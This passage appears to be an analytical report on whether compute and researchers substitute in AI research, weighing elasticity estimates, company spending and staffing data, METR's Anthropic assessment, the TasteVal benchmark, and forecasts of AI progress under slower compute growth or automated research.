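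Another difference is that the economic estimates measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times as fast. If that is right, smarter AI workers could greatly speed up progress even where more copies of the same worker would not.

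Davidson's most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train a model of the same capability with half the compute, so it can run twice as many such experiments on the same chips. Better algorithms therefore raise both inputs to research, and AK and AL replace K and L in the formula. Doubling both inputs doubles F, so F(AK, AL) equals A × F(K, L). The condition for an explosion then becomes φ + λ > 1 whatever the value of σ, so progress need not have a ceiling even if compute and labor are strong complements.

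This reply fails if useful experiments have to match the capability of the newest models. Developers use better algorithms in their largest runs too, so a test at 1% of frontier size still takes 1% of a frontier run's compute. Davidson answered that large experiments cannot be so essential, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI compute for a decade and algorithmic progress has not slowed. OpenAI's compute has grown about 4× a year and frontier training runs about 5×, so the number of large experiments it could run would have fallen by about a fifth each year. But companies hired many more researchers over the decade, which may have hidden the effect of fewer large experiments. Estimates of algorithmic progress are also too imprecise to rule out a modest slowdown.

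Overall, Davidson put ρ between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, and thought that compute would matter little in the early stages of an explosion. The formula only partly supports this, because with a thousand times as much labor and equal weights, research effort rises 32-fold if ρ is 0 but only 10-fold if it is −0.2. Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would at some point grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

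### Greenblatt's objection to the formula

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that a low elasticity is inconsistent with the field's past growth. He estimates that compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that began the deep-learning boom, while labor at the frontier grew by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, compute would now be so abundant relative to researchers that adding more would be nearly worthless.

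A calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose ρ is −0.4, compute and labor mattered equally in 2012, and compute has since grown 100-million-fold while labor has grown 1,000-fold. A 1% increase in compute would now raise research effort by only about 0.01%, compared with 0.99% for a 1% increase in labor. A company that minimized its costs would spend about 1% of its research budget on compute, but leading companies spend more on research compute than on salaries.

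Greenblatt also pointed out that the formula treats the two inputs symmetrically. He imagined a company that had today's chips but only one researcher, who was slow and of average ability. An economist there could use the same formula to conclude that a huge, brilliant workforce would make progress only a few times faster, which is clearly false. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the returns to better researchers ran out at exactly the level of today's staff.

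Davidson replied that the formula has to start from a point where both inputs are still useful. Companies today pay very high salaries for talented researchers, who in turn ask for more compute, so neither input is yet a hard limit. In Greenblatt's imaginary company, by contrast, the lone researcher could not use more chips. But Davidson accepted the historical argument against low elasticities and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2 when K measures operations.

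The objection is much weaker when K measures large experiments. Their number has not grown by eight orders of magnitude and may have fallen, so they could still be scarce relative to researchers. Companies would then have to spend more on compute every year to keep running the same number of large experiments. The disagreement therefore depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

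### The two-thirds weight on compute

Even without a hard ceiling, fixed compute would reduce the benefit of additional researchers. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated in 2025 that compute has a weight of about two-thirds in AI research and labor about one-third. If companies choose their inputs to minimize costs, each input's weight equals its share of spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, so compute's share was 59%. The share is about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff but includes their equity and a broader range of research costs. The two-thirds estimate is the average of these two figures.

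The weight matters because of the returns to research, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. If AI workers can do all the research and nothing else holds them back, progress accelerates when the returns are above 1. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Those estimates assume that the whole research input grows. With fixed compute and a Cobb-Douglas formula, only labor's third of the input grows, so the returns fall to between 0.4 and 0.6 and progress slows over time.

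Labor matters much more in most other research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts labor's share of research and development spending at about 70%, based on data from the US National Science Foundation. With that weight, the same returns would fall only to between 0.8 and 1.3, so an explosion would remain possible. But the 70% figure covers all kinds of research, and few other fields spend as much on computing as AI does.

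A spending share is a reliable weight only for small changes from the present mix, and only if companies choose that mix well. The share has also changed. In the interview with Patel, Shulman recalled that DeepMind had once spent more on salaries than on compute for experiments, but that compute had grown much faster since. Under a Cobb-Douglas formula the shares should stay constant, so the change suggests either that compute and researchers are substitutes or that experiments have become larger and more expensive. The same two explanations fit Whitfill and Wu's data.

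Davidson's point about experiments needing less compute also applies here. The two-thirds cut in returns assumes that the compute needed for a useful experiment stays the same. If better algorithms reduce that compute as quickly as they increase the supply of AI workers, both inputs grow and the cut is no longer needed.

### Limits on parallel work

A large workforce can be hard to use even with unlimited chips, because some steps in research have to follow others. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) criticizes the usual models for assuming that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process.

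AI research has similar delays, because more chips allow more training runs at once but cannot shorten a single run indefinitely. AI workers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another's experiments and combine what they learn. Copies of one model would be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge, but they may share blind spots.

Whitfill and Wu's formula allows for duplicated effort through λ, but with enough researchers F^λ can still grow without limit. Trammell adds a limit on how much research effort can be useful at once. This limit rises as tools for dividing and coordinating work improve. If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of AI workers, the usual conclusions hold. If it rises more slowly than that but still faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion happens later. If it rises even more slowly, automating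 research might raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

No one has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell still expects automated research to cause an explosion and mainly doubts forecasts of its timing. AI workers could also contribute in ways that do not depend on their number, such as by becoming more intelligent or better at choosing which experiments to run. Chan and colleagues note that long training runs may matter less if developers can keep improving the same model after its initial training.

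### Whether AI workers can replace human staff

Most of these arguments assume that AI can already do a researcher's whole job. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead models research as a set of tasks, some of which only humans can do. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 taken from *GATE*. In this model, AI progress can increase the share of tasks that AI can perform, or the work it does per unit of inference compute.

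Human-only tasks set a ceiling on research capacity. If AI can perform a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labor cannot raise capacity above

**L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))**

where L is the number of human researchers and σ is now the elasticity between tasks. When AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is about 6 times what the human staff could achieve alone. When it can do 90%, the ceiling is nearly 370 times. The last few tasks therefore matter a great deal, and the ceiling rises quickly as AI learns to do them.

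Automating more tasks is not enough by itself to cause an explosion, because a fixed supply of chips then has to cover more kinds of work. Tadepalli finds that the share of tasks automated and efficiency must both improve fast enough compared with the growth in research effort needed to find new ideas. For each, a measure of returns must exceed 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for the share of tasks, based on the growing length of tasks that AI can complete, but only 1.07 for efficiency.

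Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli cautions that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs come from noisy historical data. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, while the elasticity between tasks accounts for only 2%.

The model covers only the compute that runs AI workers and deliberately leaves out compute for experiments and training, so the 49% applies only if neither becomes a bottleneck. If experiments had a two-thirds weight in the model and still needed as much compute, the efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to far below 1.

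*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that bottleneck tasks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Its model covers the wider economy, so AI can help produce hardware and earn money for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. This result supports the view that compute and researchers can grow together, but it does not show that one can replace the other.

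Evidence from current AI use suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate even if other inputs stopped growing, provided each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research effort by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since early 2025, based on engineers' reports of how much more productive AI has made them. Those reports are probably too optimistic, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is increasing.

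### Experiments that could settle the question

A company could measure substitution directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment but expect it to be expensive. It would cost less with AI workers in place of additional human staff. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with twice as much of both.

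The survey would help establish the weights on compute and labor but would reveal little about the elasticity, σ. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 38% if σ is 0.71 and by 41% if it is 1, a difference no manager could detect. With a hundred times as many researchers, research effort would rise about fourfold and tenfold, respectively. An experiment on that scale would be affordable only with AI workers.

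Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period. The results would show when additional agents start duplicating one another's work, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that limit rises. Varying the compute for experiments separately from the number of agents would also help distinguish a shortage of experiments from poor coordination.

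Ho and Whitfill recommended randomizing researchers' compute budgets and testing whether methods discovered in small runs still work in large ones. The second proposal bears most directly on the conflict between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If small experiments reliably identify the methods that work best at the frontier, counting operations is the better approach and researchers can replace a good deal of compute. Only a few companies could run this test at full scale, because it would require training runs as large as those for their biggest models.

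## What AI companies' staffing, spending and automation show

Without such experiments, the best evidence comes from what AI companies buy, how many people they hire and how much of their research they have already automated. Compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI has grown faster than staff, but this could happen whether or not chips can replace researchers. A benchmark that gave AI models and human experts the same hardware provides clearer evidence that good judgment saves compute.

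### Compute spending per employee

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts compute spending growth at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. Anthropic's IPO filing supports the 4× figure, showing compute costs in the second quarter of 2026 that were four times those of a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

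Staff numbers have grown more slowly. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is 2.7× growth a year. Older headcounts from media reports gave about 3× a year for Anthropic and 1.7× for OpenAI. Market research firms' counts for OpenAI have been about twice as high as the media's since the end of 2023, so its staff may have grown faster than 1.7× a year.

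| Company | Compute spending, growth per year | Staff, growth per year | Compute spending per employee, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4× | 2.7× | 1.5× |
| OpenAI | 3× | 1.7× | 1.8× |

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute, or $7.5 million per employee. In 2025 it spent $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If its staff grew steadily, it had about 1,500 employees in mid-2025, so it spent $4.7 million per employee that year.

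Computing power per employee has grown faster than spending because a dollar has bought more computing power over time. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025 while its staff grew 1.7× a year, so its computing power per employee grew about 2.4× a year.

### How companies divide their spending

Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The table gives each category as a share of total expenses, including stock given to employees.

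| Category | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Other compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | – | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The Chinese companies' figures come from documents they published before selling shares in January 2026. Anthropic's come from press reports of its projections, which do not separate staff from other costs. The projections were fairly accurate, since they imply $6.8 billion of compute spending in 2025 and the company later disclosed $7.3 billion.

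Anthropic's filing gives more recent figures, but the company treats compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how much goes to training, research or customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated the split by subtracting the cost of serving customers and of free access to Claude. The table combines its estimates with the personnel costs that EconoTimes reports.

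| Anthropic's costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8× |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3× |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9× |
| Personnel | $0.54 billion | $3.15 billion | 5.9× |

Research compute therefore grew faster than compute as a whole. Personnel costs grew faster still, even though the number of employees grew more slowly than compute spending. Most of the increase in personnel costs came from stock-based pay, which rose by $1.9 billion.

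Compute's share of combined spending on research compute and personnel was 69% in the first half of 2025 and 65% a year later. For MiniMax and Z.ai, the same calculation gives 75% and 72%. All four figures are close to the two-thirds weight on compute that Ho and Whitfill estimated, but the share depends heavily on how personnel costs are counted. Without stock-based pay, Anthropic's personnel costs in the first half of 2026 were at most $1.25 billion, and compute's share was at least 83%.

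These breakdowns also leave out much of the detail an economist would want. Personnel costs include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. Research compute combines final training runs with the experiments that lead up to them, and at Anthropic it also includes employees' use of Claude in every department.

### Why a rising ratio does not prove substitution

OpenAI's computing power per employee grew 2.4× a year. As with Whitfill and Wu's data, larger experiments could explain this rise just as well as substitution of compute for labor. Frontier training runs grew about 5× a year, so the number of frontier-sized runs OpenAI could do per employee fell by about half each year.

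Anthropic's compute per employee also rises when more people use Claude, even if its research is unchanged, because it needs more chips to serve them. Hiring salespeople lowers the ratio.

The estimates of the elasticity of substitution described earlier assume that a company can choose the cheapest mix of chips and people. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and links its present capacity to purchases made 12 to 18 months earlier. Its ratio of compute to staff in any quarter therefore depends partly on what suppliers could deliver and on forecasts it made more than a year earlier.

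A better test is whether compute's share of spending rises as compute gets cheaper relative to staff, as it would if the two were substitutes. Compute's share of Anthropic's spending was nearly constant over two half-years, at 69% and 65%, but that is far too little evidence, particularly when the share can change by almost 20 points depending on how stock-based pay is counted.

Anthropic also uses some of its compute to do the work of staff. The company calculated what its internal use of Claude would cost at the prices it charges customers. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that this value first exceeded monthly personnel expenses, excluding stock-based pay, in April 2026. It grew more than 250-fold between January and September, equivalent to doubling every month.

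Anthropic's internal use of its models costs much less than the list price, because serving customers took only about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of the year. Monthly personnel expenses, excluding stock, were at most about $0.2 billion. If internal use at list price passed that level in April and kept doubling every month, it reached about $6 billion in September and cost Anthropic roughly $1 billion. That would be around 30% of its compute spending. The true share is lower if much of the growth came before April, but inference compute for AI workers has clearly become a large expense.

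Buying this compute instead of hiring more people replaces staff, but it reveals little about whether the company could manage with fewer experiments.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment, published in November 2026, is the most detailed outside study of AI's effect on research. METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

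METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents, and it held about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3× or 3×.

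This estimate uses the 1.9× acceleration in benchmark scores already described. Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7×, and adding its newest internal models raised it to 1.9×. METR attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

That attribution is less certain than the acceleration itself. According to The Indian Express, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack, and is twice what staff had reported a few months earlier. In May, METR (2026) had criticized a previous Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

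A 12-fold gain in productivity can be consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula with the two-thirds weight on compute, making labor 12 times as productive multiplies research effort by 12^(1/3), or 2.3. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.71, it multiplies research effort by 1.8. METR's range includes both results, so its assessment cannot show whether compute is a mild or a severe bottleneck.

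METR looked for bottlenecks directly and saw no evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments or training, a lack of data or limits on algorithmic progress would prevent further gains within 12 months. However, its view changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in the result.

Outsiders cannot check this part of the work because Anthropic redacted a report of about 100 pages, removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the details would reveal commercial secrets and help competitors speed up. METR kept the right to disclose how much access it had and which findings depended on removed material. Members of METR's team also disagreed with each other about some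 of the conclusions.

### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic's own figures are more dramatic than METR's, mostly because they measure activity instead of progress.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of capability gains | About 2× the earlier rate | METR, using Anthropic's data | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |
| Productivity of staff using the best internal model | About 12× | Anthropic's staff | People judge their own productivity poorly |
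| Code contributions written by Claude | Over 90% in September 2026 | Anthropic | Gives small and important changes equal weight |
| Code contributed per engineer each day | Over 45× the 2024 level | Anthropic | Measures volume, not value |
| Research and development led by Claude | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic, using its models' ratings | Relies on AI to judge AI's contribution |

The last figure comes from a post that Anthropic published in September 2026. The share was under 1% in February, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, projected from the company's data that Claude would be leading its research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A few months of data are a weak basis for that forecast. METR was told that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous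 work contributes much less.

Code volume is particularly hard to interpret. In July, when Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code as before, METR (2026) examined what this meant for researchers' productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on tasks that AI did not speed up, a Cobb-Douglas formula implies that eight times as much code makes them about 2.8 times (8^0.5) as productive overall. The result falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

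The eightfold increase in code is some evidence against a strict bottleneck. If code were useful only in fixed proportion to other work, researchers who stopped coding by hand could at most double their other work, and would have no use for more than twice as much code. This reasoning fails if much of the new code is verbose or wasted. The note gives the views of its author, Thomas Kwa, who acknowledges that others at METR disagree. One commenter reported that a team could test more product ideas once code was easier to produce, but found good ones about as often as before.

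The same formula applied to the newer figure of 45× implies that engineers would be 6.7 times as productive, well below the 12× that staff reported. Neither productivity figure translates directly into faster research, because experiments still take time and chips.

### Better judgment saves compute

Company data cannot separate the effects of good judgment and larger budgets, because both have changed at once. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) kept the budget fixed. It used a benchmark of eight research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data, training language models and predicting human preferences, to measure how much compute different researchers needed to reach the same result.

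Each participant, human or AI, acted only as the "Researcher", who decided which experiment to run, described it in general terms and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100. An attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. Since everyone had the same chip and the same programmer, differences in results came mainly from how participants chose and interpreted experiments.

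Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. The researchers tested 20 models, with six attempts per problem. If an expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

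Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that on average it reached comparable scores in less than half the chip time the best expert needed. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

This is direct evidence that better judgment can replace experimental compute. A laboratory whose researchers were 2.3 times as efficient could finish the same series of experiments in under half the time on the same chips. It would save time rather than chips because each experiment depends on the results of the one before, and running twice as many at once would leave fewer chances to learn between them.

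The multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of compute used, doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Recent models have mainly become faster at reaching good results, and have improved much more slowly at finding better ones.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having another AI model classify 540 of the final submissions. They found that every component already existed in published work. The best attempts mostly combined known methods. Experts' submissions were similar, with 72% combining known methods and 8% changing one substantially. The models were worse than the strongest experts at judging whether a small improvement was real, because they rarely repeated an experiment to measure random variation.

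The problems were much tidier than those at a frontier laboratory, and researchers could quickly check their progress against a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, two models' multipliers fell by about half, but the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. All the experiments fit on one chip, so they don't show whether good judgment saves as much compute when a method's value appears only in very large runs.

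The benchmark also didn't count thinking time toward its 40-hour limit, which covered only experiments. A typical attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. Most of that went on running AI agents, since 40 hours of chip time cost only $100 at the assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour. An expert's attempt cost $9,123, nearly all of it salary.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether more thinking would save more chip time by requiring Opus 5.0 to keep working while its experiments ran. It used experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently, for 53% more money, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain. If the gain is real, it would not justify the extra spending when the experiments cost $100, but it would be worth far more if they cost $1 million and needed about the same amount of thought.

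When Jaffe and Sherburn entered the multiplier's rapid growth into the AI Futures Model, a model of how AI might automate its own development, the estimated chance that better research judgment alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the growth will continue and that judgment improves as quickly in frontier research as it did on their eight problems.

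### How fast the supply of AI workers can grow

A laboratory has to recruit each new employee, but it can add AI workers as fast as it obtains chips to run them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.7× for Anthropic's staff.

Agent capacity also outpaced the 2.6× growth in 8-bit compute, because it depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and the agent's stored context from memory, and chips running a large model also have to pass data to each other. Newer chips have much better memory and connections, and Epoch's index of inference performance counts these as well as peak speed.

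Suppose a laboratory's chips improved at these rates, it kept the same share of them for agents and for experiments, and AI agents did all the research work. With a two-thirds weight on compute, its research effort would grow by 2.6^(2/3) × 4.6^(1/3), or 3.1× a year. If agent capacity grew only as fast as compute, research effort would grow 2.6× a year. Faster growth in agent capacity helps, but experimental compute limits much of the benefit unless the agents also learn to choose better experiments.

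Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents running frontier models at the same time. One percent of that capacity would give a company at least 330,000 agents, more than 60 for every person at Anthropic. AI companies have to balance running agents for their own work against serving customers, whose demand for tokens has been growing much faster than the supply.

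An agent is not yet equivalent to an employee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees.

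## What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

In several forecasts, AI companies' compute grows more slowly from about 2028. If algorithms improve mainly because researchers can run more experiments, a slowdown would reduce effective compute through both smaller training runs and slower algorithmic progress. If AI systems can do the research themselves, algorithms might keep improving on the same chips, or even improve faster. Forecasts based on these two assumptions differ by years. The acceleration at Anthropic in 2026 is hard to explain by compute alone, though a change in training methods may account for much of it.

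### From compute growth to longer tasks

METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it succeeds that reliably only on easier tasks. On software tasks, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

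Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to that trend if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

**Y = F(A × C)**

**rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Y is the time horizon, A is the quality of algorithms, C is training compute and E is research compute. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much running more experiments helps. The second equation has no term for researchers, so only more experiments can speed up the search for better algorithms.

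Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms (A) is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate is steady only when A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so A must grow λ/β times as fast as research compute (E) on a logarithmic scale. If training and research compute both grow at rate g, effective compute (A × C) therefore grows at (1 + λ/β) × g.

The last step concerns F. The time horizon and compute have both grown exponentially, which fits the model if a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. If γ is the ratio between those two percentages, then

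**growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute**

Since γ, λ and β are constants, halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon. For example, if compute growth slowed from 4× to 2× a year, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

The table applies this to growth rates from earlier sections. It assumes that when compute grows 4× a year, algorithms improve 3× a year and the horizon doubles every seven months.

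| Growth in compute per year | Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× (OpenAI in 2024 and 2025) | 3× | 12× | 7 months |
| 2.5× (world chip sales) | 2.1× | 5.2× | 11 months |
| 2× | 1.7× | 3.5× | 14 months |
| 1.49× (constant spending) | 1.4× | 2.0× | 24 months |

On these assumptions, growth in effective compute at constant spending would eventually fall to about 2× a year, compared with 4.5× if algorithms kept improving 3× a year.

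### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If γ is constant, a plot of horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should show a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. After they gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in 30 data points.

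The lines flattened slightly at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which left the largest model with too little for its size. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, the single slope explained 95% of the variation.

The estimated slope is about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. With the horizon doubling every seven months, that slope implies that effective compute grew about 14× a year, close to the central estimate of 15×. The paper attributes 3.5× a year to algorithms, with an interval of 1.9× to 37×.

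Two families are not much evidence, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. The test also covers only the first equation. Models in a family share the same algorithms, so comparing them cannot show whether research compute is what improves algorithms. The claim that a compute slowdown would also slow algorithmic progress depends on the assumption that it is.

### Forecasts under OpenAI's spending plan

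Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays close to its historical trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

If compute growth slows, the first model with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon always trails the 50% horizon and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown begins. Shorter tasks are delayed less, by about two years for one-week tasks at 50% reliability, because models make most of the necessary progress before the slowdown.

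These delays assume that γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which extra compute helps less as models get larger. This version fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, and it raises the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

The spending plan is now more than a year old, and OpenAI's spending has sped up since. A higher starting point would bring the milestones forward, but after a slowdown each doubling of the horizon would still take just as long.

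### The two-thirds weight

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the second equation by replacing E with E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is research labor. They set α to 0.67 and λ/β to 0.95, and assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6× a year. Under these assumptions, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If hiring slowed along with chip spending, the reduction would return to 50%.

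In that formula, α is the weight on labor. The paper takes the 0.67 from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, where it is the weight on compute. Ho and Whitfill's own arithmetic confirms this. They divided the growth rate of algorithms, 1.1 in natural logarithms, by the weighted growth of compute and staff:

**1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.95**

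With the weights the other way round, the answer would be 1.10. The appendix therefore appears to have swapped them.

Swapping the weights on labor and compute makes little difference to the slowdown forecast. If compute had been growing 3.7× a year, the rate Ho and Whitfill used, halving its growth would reduce horizon growth by 43% with the larger weight on labor and by 47% with the larger weight on compute. In either case, training runs would be smaller than on the earlier trend, and in this model no number of researchers can fully make up for that.

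Labor's weight matters much more if compute stops growing and AI does the research. In that case, using the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the returns to research, progress could accelerate with a labor weight of two-thirds but not one-third.

### Models of progress on fixed compute

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated what happens when a company's compute stays constant but AI does all its research. The simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher at the company with 30 equally capable AI workers that think 30 times as fast.

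Their equation for algorithmic progress is the same as the one with labor above, except that research labor grows in proportion to A. Better software allows the same chips to do more thinking, which produces better software. With research compute fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λα − β), so every time A doubles, the time needed for the next doubling changes by a factor of

**2^(β − λα)**

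Doublings get faster if r = λα ÷ β is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. If r were 1.2 and λα were 0.5, for example, each doubling would take about 94% as long as the one before. After ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, the next would take a little over half as long as the first.

Three uncertain inputs drive the results.

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress when AI takes over research | 2× to 32× | 8× |
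| Returns to research on fixed compute (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Possible efficiency gains before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | – |

The simulations give about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce at least three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce ten. Davidson and Houlden count a tenfold increase in effective compute as a year of progress, so three years means a thousandfold increase without any new chips. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. The model also assumes that nobody pauses to check the new systems for safety.

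The models differ mainly in r, the returns to AI labor when compute is fixed. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, labor has no effect and r is zero, so algorithmic progress fades out if research compute stops growing. Ho and Whitfill's weights and their estimate of 0.95 for λ/β give an r of about 0.3, which means that AI labor helps but each doubling takes longer than the last. Davidson and Houlden's median is 1.2, partly because they count gains in AI workers' intelligence as well as their number. They also assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which rules out a hard ceiling.

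The two papers do not strictly contradict each other, because Whitfill and colleagues state that their forecast applies only until AI labor can sustain progress by itself. The practical disagreement is over how soon that could happen.

### The AI Futures forecasts

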